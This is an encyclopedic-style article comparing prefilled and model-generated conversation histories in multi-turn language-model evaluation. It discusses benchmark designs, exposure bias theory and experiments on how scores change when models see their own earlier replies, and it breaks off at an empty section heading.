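# Prefilled versus model-generated conversation histories in long-dialogue evaluation

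## What are prefilled and model-generated conversation histories?

Prefilled and model-generated conversation histories are two ways of supplying the earlier part of a dialogue when researchers test how a language model behaves late in it. A chatbot may follow an instruction in its first reply and drop it by its tenth, and a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule) made of single questions won't reveal this. To grade a tenth reply, an evaluator needs nine earlier exchanges. People or another model write a prefilled history in advance, so every model under test continues the same transcript. In a model-generated history, the model under test writes its own replies, one after another, until the conversation reaches the point of interest.

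Researchers call both procedures multi-turn evaluation, but their scores are less interchangeable the more a model's later replies depend on what the earlier replies looked like and who wrote them.

### How an evaluator can write the past

A chat model retains nothing between calls. The application stores the messages and, each time the user writes a new one, sends the whole conversation again, with every message labelled as the user's or the assistant's. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless by default and tells developers to send the full history with each request. *Conversation state* describes OpenAI's text-generation requests the same way and shows how to construct a past conversation by hand. Anthropic also has a beta feature that keeps a conversation on its servers for a few minutes so that the developer sends only the new messages,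 but the model still works from a transcript.

Nothing in such a transcript proves who wrote the assistant's lines. Anthropic tells developers outright that earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude, and the sample code includes a greeting that the developer typed. In OpenAI's *Create a conversation*, a reference page, messages with the assistant label are "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions". Evaluators rely on that presumption. A reply that an annotator typed a year ago arrives in the same slot as a reply that the model gave a minute ago. (The two may still differ in form. A real Claude response can contain blocks of reasoning and tool calls next to its text, and a typed-in reply often has only the text.)

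The *tested model* is the model whose behaviour the evaluation is meant to measure, and the *scored turn* is the graded reply, often the last one. The *history* is every user and assistant message before the scored turn. In a *prefilled history*, the evaluator supplied the assistant messages, and the tested model did not produce them in that conversation. If someone wrote or checked those messages to ensure they are correct, the history is also a *gold history*, which some papers call a "golden context" or "ground-truth trajectory". In a *model-generated history*, the tested model produced every assistant message turn by turn during the test.

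Many papers make the same distinction by calling text sampled from the tested model *on-policy* and text from any other source *off-policy*. The terms come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. A language model's policy is the probability it gives to each possible reply. The labels depend on which model is being tested, so a reply by GPT-4 is on-policy in a test of GPT-4 and off-policy in a test of Llama.

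Anthropic uses the word "prefill" more narrowly, to mean text in an assistant message at the very end of the request, which the model then continues. For example, a developer who wants a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question can supply "The answer is (" and let the model write the letter. *Response prefill* is a clearer name, since the supplied words begin the model's reply. Anthropic's interface accepts response prefills for Claude 4.5 and earlier models and returns an error for later ones. This restriction doesn't affect prefilled histories, and the guide's example of a developer-written earlier message runs on Claude Opus 5.5.

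### One question after two pasts

Suppose a user is planning a walking holiday in Scotland. In turn 1 she asks the assistant to use metric units throughout. She then asks about routes, huts, buses and boots, and in turn 4 she asks how high Ben Nevis is. In turn 8 she asks how long the last day's walk will be. The grader passes an answer in kilometres and fails one in miles.

In the prepared version, an editor wrote the seven replies before turn 8, and every figure in them is metric, including the height of Ben Nevis, given as 1,345 metres. In the generated version, the tested model wrote those replies, and in turn 4 it mistakenly gave the height in feet, as 4,413. The user moved on to her next question without objecting. Her message in turn 8 is word for word the same in both versions.

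The same question tests different things in the two histories. After the prepared transcript, the model can get the right unit from the instruction in turn 1 or from the earlier replies, which all comply with it. A model that had lost track of the instruction could still pass by copying those replies. After the slip, the earlier replies are inconsistent, so the model has to go back to the instruction to determine the right unit. It may do so, or it may treat imperial units as acceptable from then on. The prepared transcript can't show which it would do, because it contains no slip.

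Generated histories also vary between runs and models. On a second run the same model may answer turn 4 in metres, and another model may slip in turn 6 or not at all. A turn 8 score averaged over many generated histories therefore shows how the model behaves after the kinds of history it tends to produce, with slips as frequent as the model makes them. A score on the prepared transcript shows how the model behaves after one particular history, which it might never have produced. An evaluator could want either score, but the claim "the model remembers instructions at turn 8" is ambiguous until we know which one it is based on.

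A history is prefilled because of where the assistant's words came from, regardless of their quality, so it can contain errors. For example, the editor could deliberately write 4,413 feet into turn 4, and every tested model would then have the same error in its history.

### Who writes each side

A conversation has two writers, and the evaluator has a choice for each. A person, another model or the tested model can write the assistant turns. On the other side, the user turns can come from a *fixed user script*, meaning messages written in advance and sent whatever the model replies. They can come from a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the user and reacts to what it reads. Or a real person can type them. The walking holiday looks like this in each of the nine combinations:

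| Writer of the assistant turns | Fixed user script | User simulator | Real person as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | An editor writes eight questions and seven metric answers | An annotator answers a simulated walker in metric units | Two annotators act out the conversation, or one plays both parts |
| Another model | Another model answers the questions, and an editor corrects any feet | Two models converse, and the evaluator saves the transcript | A walker plans the trip with another model, and the evaluator saves the transcript |
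| The tested model | The questions arrive in order, whatever the model replied | The simulated walker reads "4,413 feet" and may object | The walker reads "4,413 feet" and may object, convert it or give up |

In a prefilled history, a person or another model wrote the assistant turns, and the whole transcript is fixed before the tested model sees it. The user turns may come from a real person who reacted to every reply, but those replies didn't come from the tested model. The user's messages can depend on the tested model's replies only if that model writes the assistant turns and the user's messages aren't scripted in advance.

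In the example, a simulated walker who answers the slip with "metres, please" repeats the instruction, which makes turn 8 easier. With scripted messages, the slip goes uncorrected, and a message may also not fit the reply before it. Two model-generated designs can therefore differ considerably.

### Why some evaluators prepare the history

For *MT-Bench-101*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write dialogues for thirteen kinds of task, had five annotators screen each one, and kept the 1,388 that all five judged to be of high quality. The tested model replies at each turn, but the history it sees contains the prepared replies instead of its own. Bai, Liu and colleagues call this history a golden context and give two reasons for using it. The first is coherence, because later turns build on earlier ones, especially in tasks where the assistant has to ask the user clarifying questions,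 and a curated history makes the dialogue smoother and more rational. The second is fairness, because models are easier to compare when the history stays constant and only the newest reply varies.

Two of the thirteen tasks suggest a stronger argument than either. In the self-correction task, the assistant's first answer was wrong and the user rightly complains. In the self-affirmation task, the first answer was right and the user wrongly complains. One published example has an assistant that correctly names Novak Djokovic as the 2021 Australian Open champion and a user who thought it was Dominic Thiem. A model that wrote its own first answers would get some right and some wrong, and the evaluator could not decide in advance which of the two tests it was taking. Here the prepared history sets up the condition under study. (The self-correction histories are prefilled but, strictly speaking,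 not gold, since they contain a deliberate error.)

Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues (2025), in *CONFETTI*, considered three designs for testing function calling, in which a model issues commands to software such as a travel-booking system. A user simulator can adapt as the conversation changes, but its errors can obscure how well the tested model did. A script of user messages is written for one path through the conversation, so a model that takes another path is penalised. The researchers chose a gold history because it isolates the model's behaviour at each turn and lets them compare its command directly with the correct one.

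The researchers had annotators write 109 conversations for the benchmark, with the same person playing both the user and the agent, and then cut each conversation off just before every function call. The tested model receives everything up to the cut, including the results of earlier calls, and must produce the next call. The researchers chose human writers because model-written data might favour certain model families. They acknowledge that a deployed model has its own replies as context and warn that the gold history may inflate scores on later turns.

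*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different confound, which is that a low score late in a conversation may only mean that the last question is hard. It uses final questions from AlpacaEval, an existing set of single questions, and puts related exchanges before them, for up to eight user turns in all. A judge model compares the tested model's last reply with a reply to the same question asked on its own. GPT-4 wrote the intermediate assistant turns. Because these turns are fixed, every tested model sees the same history, which removes a source of noise and makes results easier to compare between models. The design suits the material because every user message is self-contained and makes sense whoever wrote the reply before it.

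The remaining two cases are less about control and more about making good conversations. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) studAies retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from passages fetched by a search system. Annotators chatted with a live system in which Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, drafted each answer. Before asking the next question, the annotator repaired the answer where needed to make it faithful to the passages, appropriate, natural and complete. Annotators made repairs on 92% of the turns. The researchers divided the resulting 110 conversations into 842 tasks, each made up of the conversation so far and one new question. They did not test Mixtral 8x7B because it had helped to write the conversations.

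Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) automated more of the work in *MultiChallenge*. One model planned a conversation, a second played the user and tried to provoke a mistake, and a third played the assistant. For each conversation, the researchers drew the assistant at random from six leading models so that the benchmark would not be fitted to one model's weaknesses. Human annotators then edited the conversations and kept only those on which at least three of the six models failed. The finished benchmark has 273 conversations of at most ten turns, and the tested model writes only the last reply.

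A prepared history also requires fewer model calls. Testing turn 8 of the walking holiday conversation takes one call, compared with eight if the tested model writes every reply itself.

### Why others let the tested model write it

The most direct objection to prepared histories comes from Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2025), who argue in *TOOLSANDBOX* that a benchmark built on predefined, off-policy dialogues cannot assess how an agent performs under its own policy. In one of their scenarios, a user wants to send a message from a phone whose cellular service is off. The agent might look up the contact first, switch on the service first, or try to send the message, get an error, switch on the service and try again. All of these can succeed. A fixed transcript makes these choices for the agent, so it cannot test whether the agent recovers from its own mistakes, which is a large part of what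 its users care about.

In ToolSandbox, the researchers write only the user's goal, the opening message, the state of the phone, and a list of events that must or must not happen. GPT-4o plays the user, and the tested model does everything on the assistant's side. The conversation can take any course and is graded by matching its events against the list.

Simulated users make errors, a drawback that Alkhouli and colleagues chose to avoid. Lu and colleagues had annotators check 1,032 conversations for such errors. When the simulator's prompt contained only the user's goal, it gave made-up information in 12.4% of conversations and failed to follow its instructions in 6.2%. After the researchers added sample dialogues and a statement of what the user does and doesn't know, the rates fell to about 7% and under 1%. The total error rate was close to 8% with each of the three models tested, so they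 conclude that the simulator should not distort comparisons. The similar rates support this conclusion but don't settle it, because equally frequent errors could still lower one model's score more than another's.

Other researchers adopt model-generated histories with less argument. *Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,501 three-turn conversations in eight languages. Each turn adds an instruction that a program can check, such as to answer in capital letters. The model replies to each message before the next is added, so its context at the third message includes its own two earlier replies. The passage describing this procedure gives no reason for it beyond the paper's general aim of reflecting how people use chatbots. The average accuracy of o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 0.877 at the first turn to 0.707 at the third, but this decline combines the effect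 of the added instructions with any effect of the model's own earlier replies. The design also let the researchers examine how well models recover from errors in earlier turns, and they found that strong reasoning helps.

MT-Bench, an older and widely used benchmark, works the same way on a smaller scale. It has 80 pairs of questions, and in its standard implementation the tested model answers the second question with its own first answer in the context.

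The names of these benchmarks are a poor guide to their design. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn research, discusses MT-Bench, MT-Bench-101 and Multi-IF together as instruction-following tests, although MT-Bench-101 supplies the earlier replies and Multi-IF does not. Sorted by who wrote what, the eight look like this:

| Benchmark | Assistant turns in the history | User turns | What the grader marks |
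|---|---|---|---|
| MultiChallenge, by Sirdeshmukh and colleagues | One of six models, then human editors | A model playing the user, then human editors | The last reply |
| MT-Bench-101, by Bai and colleagues | GPT-4, with human screening | GPT-4, with human screening | Every reply; the lowest mark counts |
| MTRAG, by Katsis and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B, with human repairs | Annotators in a live chat | One reply per task, with a task for each turn |
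| CONFETTI, by Alkhouli and colleagues | Annotators | The same annotators | Every function call; other replies in a separate test |
| TurnWise, by Graf and colleagues | GPT-4 | Synthetic questions, then one from AlpacaEval | The last reply |
| Multi-IF, by He and colleagues | The tested model | Fixed script of three messages | Every reply |
| MT-Bench | The tested model | Fixed script of two messages | Both replies |
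| ToolSandbox, by Lu and colleagues | The tested model | GPT-4o as user simulator | The whole conversation, against a list of events |

Who wrote the conversation history can affect what a test measures. Self-coherence, one of the four categories in MultiChallenge, tests whether a model upholds its earlier statements when the user contradicts them. In one item, the assistant explains that the user must register a new e-reader after connecting it to Wi-Fi. Some turns later, the user says that, with the Wi-Fi working, all that's left is to choose a book. A good reply mentions the registration. However, the tested model wrote the earlier instructions only if it was randomly chosen as the assistant for that item. For every other model, the item measures whether it upholds another model's statement presented as its own, and it might respond differently to a statement it had actually written.

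## Why might the two kinds of history give different scores?

When the last question is the same in both designs, as in turn 8 of the walking holiday example, any systematic difference between the scores comes from the earlier messages. Its size depends on how much the two sets of histories differ and how strongly the tested model responds to those differences.

### The gap as a difference between two averages

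Let h stand for a history and m(h) for the tested model's expected score on the reply that follows it. (The score is an expectation because a model that samples its words may answer well on one run and badly on the next.) Let p(h) be the probability that h arises when the tested model writes its own replies, and q(h) the probability that h comes up in the evaluator's prepared set. Then, with each sum running over all possible histories:

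score on model-generated histories = Σ p(h) m(h)

score on prefilled histories = Σ q(h) m(h)

gap = Σ (q(h) − p(h)) m(h)

A positive gap means that the prepared histories give the higher score. The function m describes the tested model, so it is the same in both designs, and only the weights on the histories change.

The gap is zero if the two kinds of history have the same distribution. It is also zero if the score doesn't depend on the history, which is roughly true of a question like "What is the capital of Peru?" asked after a long discussion of boots. Scores on the self-contained questions in TurnWise depend less on the history than scores on the e-reader item in MultiChallenge, where the right answer depends on what the assistant said earlier. Otherwise, the gap is zero only if histories that raise the score happen to offset histories that lower it.

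If scores run from 0 to 1, the gap is at most the *total variation distance* between p and q, which is half the sum of |q(h) − p(h)| over all histories. In the worst case, the model scores 1 after every history that is more likely under q than under p, and 0 after all others. The gap is then the total probability by which q exceeds p on those histories, which equals the total variation distance. This distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no history in common.

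For long text, the distance is nearly always close to 1. Suppose the prepared transcript for the walking holiday has seven replies of 100 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), and the tested model would give each of those tokens a probability of one half. The chance that it would write exactly this transcript is one half to the power of 700, or about 1 in 10^211. The distance is therefore almost exactly 1, and the bound only limits the gap to between −1 and 1, which we already knew.

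The bound is loose because total variation treats two histories as completely different even if they differ only by a comma. If the score depends on the history only through some feature, such as the number of slips into imperial units, the same bound applies to the distributions of that feature, which may overlap a great deal. But an evaluator can't determine from theory alone which features a particular model responds to.

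### Why reweighting the prepared histories fails

Importance sampling is a standard statistical correction for sampling from the wrong distribution. The evaluator could weight the score for each prepared history h by p(h)/q(h), where p(h) is the probability that the tested model would produce h and q(h) is the probability of drawing h for the prepared set. Histories that the model would often produce then count for more. The weighted mean equals the model-generated score on average, provided that every history the model might produce has some chance of appearing in the prepared set.

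Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, explain why it works badly over long sequences. The weight of a whole sequence is a product with one factor per step, and the variance of such a product can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In a dialogue, each factor is the probability that the tested model gives to a token divided by the probability that the original author gave to it. (The factors for the user's messages cancel if the user behaves the same way in both designs.)

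Even small disagreements compound quickly. If the factors are independent, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of only 0.1, each has a mean square of 1.01. Over 700 tokens, the mean squared weight is then 1.01 to the power of 700, or about 1,060. By the usual rule of thumb, a thousand prepared transcripts would carry about as much information as one conversation that the model wrote itself, because a few transcripts would have enormous weights and the rest would hardly count.

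*VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same exponential growth during language model training. There, the mismatched text often comes from a slightly older copy of the model being trained, which should match that model much more closely than a human annotator or another company's model would.

The known refinements don't make the method work for this purpose. One is to weight each step's score only by the factors up to that step. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that this doesn't necessarily reduce the variance in problems of finite length. If only the last turn is scored, this refinement changes nothing, since every earlier factor still applies.

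Liu, Tang and colleagues propose comparing how often two policies visit each situation, regardless of the path that led there. This helps when many paths lead to the same situation. In one of their examples, an agent moves around a circle, and two policies that usually move it in opposite directions visit every position equally often. In conversations, different paths rarely lead to the same situation, because the situation at turn 8 is the entire transcript so far.

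Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, adapted the idea to dialogue by using a pretrained language model to represent conversations, so that data from one history can inform estimates for similar ones. Their estimates tracked human ratings better than earlier automatic methods. They also point out that conventional reweighting requires recorded data that cover what the tested system might say, which is hardly possible with language, and that some methods need the probabilities of the recorded replies, which are unknown when a human wrote them. With a single prepared transcript per test item, the data lack this coverage entirely, and no choice of weights can make up for that.

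### An old problem in training

Researchers in control and reinforcement learning noticed a similar mismatch in training before it became a concern for models that write text. A language model learns to predict each token from the true tokens before it, which is called *teacher forcing*. When it writes, it has to continue from its own tokens. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues warned in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) that early mistakes could quickly grow, because they lead the model into situations it never saw in training.

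Their remedy was to choose at random, at each training step, whether to feed the model the true previous token or its own guess, and to use its guesses more often as training went on. On image captioning, this raised a standard measure of overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Feeding in random tokens instead of the model's guesses gave 29.2, so a small part of the gain may have come from noise of any kind. Training on the model's own guesses from the start lowered the score to 11.2.

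Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named the mismatch *exposure bias* because the model has been exposed only to real text, never to its own. *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) points out that researchers often mention *error propagation* together with exposure bias, although it is a separate idea. Exposure bias is the mismatch itself, which in the notation above means that p and q differ. Error propagation is the accumulation of errors that may result from the mismatch, and it requires m(h) to be lower after model-generated histories. A benchmark with gold histories is a form of teacher forcing at test time, using whole replies instead of tokens.

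The best-known estimate of the possible damage comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates an earlier theorem by Ross and Bagnell. If the system makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters, its total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because the system may make a mistake at any of the T steps and, in the worst case, keep failing at every remaining step.

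Some problems do show this quadratic growth, such as a sequence-prediction task cited by Ross and colleagues in which each output depends on the previous one. With ε at 5% and T at 20, their formula gives about 6 expected mistakes, compared with 1 if the error rate on correct inputs held throughout and 20 at the theorem's upper limit. They also show that growth is linear if a system performs well in the situations its own actions create and the expert could recover from any wrong action within a few steps. Recovery therefore matters as much as the error rate, but a gold history doesn't test it because it contains none of the model's mistakes.

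Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to dialogues in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*. They prove that the mismatch between two sets of histories at a given turn is at most the sum of the differences between the two writers' replies at earlier turns. In their example, a maths tutor makes a small logical error, the student objects or gets confused, and the tutor then faces a conversation unlike the expert transcripts it learned from.

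The theorem is about training, but it holds for any two policies, so it also covers the writer of a prepared history and the tested model. But it has the same weakness as the total variation bound. Two writers' distributions over whole replies are usually almost disjoint by the end of the first reply, so the bound is already close to its maximum at turn 2.

### How serious is exposure bias?

Researchers disagree about whether exposure bias does much harm in practice. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* with a small-scale version of the comparison between prefilled and model-generated histories. They had a model trained on Wikipedia continue passages that came either from real articles or from the model itself, and human raters graded the continuations from 0 to 5.

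The average quality grade was 3.61 after 60 tokens of real text and 3.59 after 60 tokens of the model's own text. The average grades for consistency with the passage were 3.93 and 3.80. Neither difference grew noticeably as the passage lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens. The consistency grades were somewhat unfair to the model's own text, because flaws in a passage can make any continuation look less consistent. When the researchers shuffled the words of a real passage, the model still gradually returned to reasonable prose, which they call self-recovery.

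Arora, El Asri and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022). They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue Wikipedia passages up to a total of 512 tokens. At each step they measured how far its predictions departed from those of a reference model, a copy of GPT-2 with further training on Wikipedia. The total departure grew almost in proportion to the square of the length. It was 61% larger than it would have been if errors had not accumulated when GPT-2 always chose the most probable token, and 39% larger when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities.

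The two results conflict less than they seem to. He, Zhang and colleagues judged short continuations after at most about a hundred tokens, while Arora and colleagues added up differences in probability over several hundred tokens. A model's predictions can differ greatly from a reference before a human reader notices much wrong with the text. Neither experiment involved a conversation, and both used models far weaker than current ones, so neither is a good basis for estimating the size of the gap today.

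*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) found that the quadratic penalty can be avoided. If the family of models in training includes one that matches the expert exactly, training uses the logarithmic loss that is standard for language models, and the total reward stays within a fixed range, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy doesn't have to increase with length. Without an exact match, avoiding error amplification is still possible in principle, but there is a limit to what efficient algorithms can achieve, according to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025).

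Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give an example in which standard training multiplies the smallest achievable error by a factor that grows with sequence length. No token in the example depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake can't cause a later one. The model uses a single adjustable number for both a common context and a rare one. With the best choice of that number, the error over a whole sequence would shrink as sequences got longer. But the rare context dominates the training loss so much that the model fits the common context badly, and its error doesn't shrink. Error amplification that grows with length is therefore not enough to show that a model's early mistakes cause later ones.

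An evaluator doesn't need to settle this dispute about how training might make a model sensitive to its own text, because the gap between the two evaluation designs depends on whether the finished model is sensitive, for whatever reason. Many chat models are now trained on their own replies, which might reduce this sensitivity. But Wang and colleagues note that one common approach to training on dialogues takes the history from fixed logs and has the model write only the newest reply, so the model practises on prefilled histories.

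### A toy model of compounding errors

Suppose the chance of a wrong reply is 5% plus half the share of earlier replies that were wrong. In a gold history that share is zero, so the error rate is 5% at both turn 2 and turn 200. When the history contains the model's own replies, each error makes later errors more likely, and the error rate rises toward 10%, the solution of r = 0.05 + 0.5r. If the evaluator instead prepares a history in which half the replies are wrong, the error rate is 30%.

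The model's own error rate approaches 10% gradually, and at turn 20 it is 9.4% on average. Over a conversation of 20 turns, the two designs compare as follows:

| Quantity | Gold histories | The model's own histories |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong reply at turn 20 | 5% | 9.4% |
| Expected number of wrong replies in 20 turns | 1.0 | 1.75 |
| Chance of 20 correct replies in a row | 36%, by multiplication | 36%, by counting flawless conversations |

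The two designs give different error rates but the same probability that the model completes a conversation without any error. In a flawless conversation, every reply follows a flawless history, and after such a history the model has a 95% chance of replying correctly. The probability of 20 correct replies in a row is therefore 0.95^20, or about 36%. An evaluator can calculate this figure from gold histories without running any full conversations. Using the model's long-run accuracy of 90% instead would give 12%, which is too low because that average includes replies to histories that already contain errors.

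Alkhouli and colleagues rely on similar logic in CONFETTI to score chains, in which the agent must make several function calls before it returns to the user. For example, it may need to look up an employee's ID before it can check how many days of holiday she has left. They multiply the model's accuracy on each call, with the correct earlier calls and their results already in the context. For chains of two calls, the best model in their tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.46%. (The accuracies include partial credit for text that is close to the right answer, so the product is only roughly a probability of success.)

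The calculation assumes that the model is as accurate after gold replies as it would be after its own correct replies. This may be false even if every gold reply is perfect. If clear, uniform gold replies lowered the error rate from 5% to 3%, the estimated chance of a flawless conversation would rise from 36% to 54%, even though the model's real conversations had not changed. Small errors in the measured accuracy also compound.

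The coefficient of one half is also invented. If it were zero, the gap would disappear. Estimating it for real models requires experiments that place known errors in the history.

### Where the two histories differ

Correctness is the most obvious difference, but a prepared history can also differ from the model's own in style and length. If the editor of the walking-holiday conversation wrote three-sentence replies and the tested model tends to write ten paragraphs, the instruction to use metric units will be much further back in the generated conversation by turn 8. The model may also imitate the brevity or layout of the prepared replies. If it does, a grader who rewards concise answers would be giving the model credit for the editor's habits.

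The earlier replies also commit the assistant to recommendations and claims. Suppose the editor recommended a high route with a long last day in turn 3, while the tested model would have recommended a valley route with a short one. The question in turn 8 then has the same wording in both conversations but a different correct answer in each, and one answer may be harder to work out. The prepared transcript may also commit the model to a false claim that it would have rejected, and it then cannot be both consistent and accurate. The model's own history can contain false claims too, but those are ones it was likely to make.

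If the user reacts to the assistant's replies, her messages will also differ between the two histories. The gap in scores then includes the effects of both the assistant's words and the user's responses to them. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) isolates the effect of the assistant's words by altering its replies while replaying the user's recorded messages, which deliberately leaves out any change in what the user would have said.

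A reasoning model writes out intermediate work before its visible answer, and the application may hide this work from the user. The two kinds of history can therefore differ in ways that a reader of the transcript may not see. When the tested model recommended a route in turn 3, it might have calculated the distance for every day and shown only the total. If the interface keeps this reasoning in the context, the model can look up the last day's distance in turn 8. A prepared reply comes with no such reasoning, so the model has to calculate the distance in turn 8.

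If the interface drops the reasoning from past turns, the model doesn't have it at turn 8 in either design. The histories still differ indirectly, because the tested model's reasoning shaped its own visible replies but not the editor's. Interfaces and models differ in what they keep, so the same model can show different gaps under different settings. An evaluator who reports a gap for a reasoning model should say whether its earlier reasoning was still in the context.

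### Which design gives the higher score?

The toy model gives one reason to expect better scores with gold histories than with model-generated ones. Another is that correct earlier turns can act as worked examples, which is the basis for Alkhouli and colleagues' warning about inflated later scores. The model sees how the annotators formatted their function calls and which calls had to come before others, and it can copy both.

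They suspect that this happened with Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, which appeared to do better in longer conversations. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by letting the model continue from its own calls. Only 25 of the examples compared came from conversations with eleven or more user turns, and those conversations may have differed from the shorter ones in other ways. A model that makes good use of a long context would also produce the same pattern.

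Prepared histories can also lead to lower scores than model-generated ones. A prepared history may contain deliberate errors, as in the self-correction task of MT-Bench-101, and in the toy model a half-wrong history triples the long-run error rate. It may also lack reasoning that the tested model would have used, or commit the model to a plan that it handles badly. MultiChallenge kept only conversations that several leading models failed, so its histories are probably harder than those a model would typically produce.

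A model can even do worse after correct text because someone else wrote it. He, Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in ScratchGAN, a text generator trained without teacher forcing. In most of their measurements, its next-word predictions were closer to the target distribution after its own text than after text from the target distribution. ScratchGAN is a small research system and its overall quality was poor, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots.

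The same benchmark can have gaps in both directions. If gold histories raise the score by ten points on half the items and lower it by ten on the other half, the two designs have the same average even though the history affected every item. To find out whether the designs are interchangeable, an evaluator therefore has to compare them item by item, with enough repeated runs to separate the effect of the history from the model's ordinary variation.

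## How much do scores change when a model receives its own replies?

The most direct way to measure the effect is to ask a model the same questions after two histories, one with prepared replies and one with its own. Researchers did this with question-answering systems in 2020 and 2021, before chat models became common. Scores fell by about 4 to 15 points out of 100 when the systems received their own answers. Experiments with chat models more often delete the model's replies or replace them with something else. The average effects in these experiments are smaller, but the averages combine large gains on some tasks with large losses on others.

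### The early comparisons

The early systems could do little more than answer a series of questions about a short text. Their test conversations came from pairs of people, one asking and one answering. The standard procedure used gold histories, meaning that the history contained the human's earlier answers regardless of what the system had said.

Mandya, O'Neill and colleagues (2020), in *Do not let the history haunt you*, replaced the human answers in the conversation history with the system's own. They tested SDNet, which reads the two previous answers along with each question, on CoQA, a set of conversations about stories, school exam texts, news and Wikipedia articles. They measured F1, which rates an answer from 0 to 100 by the words it shares with the human answer. SDNet scored 76.0 when given human answers and 71.6 when given its own. (The paper's text gives the first figure as 76.6,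 which doesn't fit its scores for the separate types of text.) The score fell for every type of text, by 3.3 points for Wikipedia articles and up to 5.2 for news.

One example shows how an error spreads. In a story about a girl and her dog walking into the woods, the questioner asked how the dog felt, and SDNet wrongly answered "little". The next question was "How did he feel?" SDNet answered correctly when its history contained the human answer, which says that the dog was acting very interested. When its history contained "little" instead, SDNet replied that he was thinking of turning back, which is what the girl was thinking.

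The drop was partly due to training, since SDNet had learned only from conversations with human answers. On the children's stories, the researchers trained it further with a variant of Bengio and colleagues' scheduled sampling, which mixed SDNet's own answers with the human ones. Its score with its own answers in the history rose from 54.1 to 59.1, compared with 61.6 for the original system with human answers. This closed two-thirds of the gap, although some of the gain may have come from training for longer. The experiment tested only one system.

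*Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) also replaced the prefilled replies with the model's own, for four systems. It used QuAC, a dataset in which the questioner can't see the text that the answers come from. For comparison, people held 1,446 live conversations with the systems, and annotators judged whether each answer was correct.

| System | F1 after human answers | F1 after its own answers | Accuracy in live conversations |
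|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2 | 54.6 | 82.6% |
| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 49.6 | 81.0% |
| HAM | 65.4 | 57.2 | 87.8% |
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 61.2 | 87.9% |

GraphFlow lost 15.3 points, about twice as many as each of the other models, and dropped from third place to last. It also came last in the live conversations, so only the test with gold histories ranked it above BERT. Much of the loss came from questions that the text doesn't answer. GraphFlow recognised 59% of these when the earlier answers were human, but only 33% when they were its own.

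This is some evidence that gold histories can give the wrong ranking, but only two systems swapped places, and they were just 1.6 points apart in live conversation. Every automatic test also agreed with human judgments less than 70% of the time on which of two systems did better on a given text, so none was a close substitute for human evaluation.

Besides the systems' own errors, F1 drops because the questions were written to follow the human answers, and some stop making sense without them. In one conversation, the questioner asks for a band's first song, the human answers "Punch in the Face", and the next question is "How did it fare?" If the system had instead replied that it couldn't answer, the "it" in the next question would refer to nothing. Li and colleagues checked 100 conversations with ExCorD and found that 23% of the questions had become invalid. About a sixth of these still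 made sense but now had a different correct answer, so a correct reply could lower the system's score.

Using software to detect unclear references and insert the missing names changed no system's score by more than 1.4 points. Unclear references may therefore explain little of the drop in scores, but the software missed over a quarter of the invalid questions and didn't address the other kinds of mismatch.

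Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?*, studied the same mismatch from the user's side. MultiWOZ is a collection of conversations in which a user looks for restaurants, hotels and similar services. In the standard test, the system writes its own replies, but the user's messages come from a recorded conversation. In one example, the system asks which part of town the user would like to eat in, and the recorded user answers, "Expensive would be great," because the question in the original conversation was about price.

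The researchers replaced the recorded user messages with a simulator that reacts to the system. MTTOD met the user's goals in 91.0% of these conversations, up from 85.4% with the recorded messages. It had scored best in the standard test, but UBAR overtook it with the simulator. The comparison shows that a fixed user script can make a system's own replies look worse than they are. It doesn't measure the effect of gold replies, because the system wrote its own replies in both versions. The 91.0% may also be too high, since the simulator learned from the same dataset and may be easier to deal with than a person. When the researchers trained a system and the simulator together, success rose to nearly 98%, but they found signs that this training made the replies worse.

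Researchers studying chat models began to ask whether a model's own mistakes explain its poor performance late in a conversation. In *MT-Eval*, Kwan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave eleven models the same requests in a conversation and on their own. All eleven scored lower in the conversation, by 0.33 points out of 10 for GPT-4 and by 2.08 for Llama-2-chat-13B. The researchers then read 200 replies from five of the best models, choosing the replies whose scores had dropped most. They attributed 48% of these to errors that had built up earlier in the conversation and nearly all the rest to ignored instructions. Because these were the worst cases, the 48% isn't an estimate of how often earlier errors cause later ones in general.

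### Replacing the replies with "Acknowledged"

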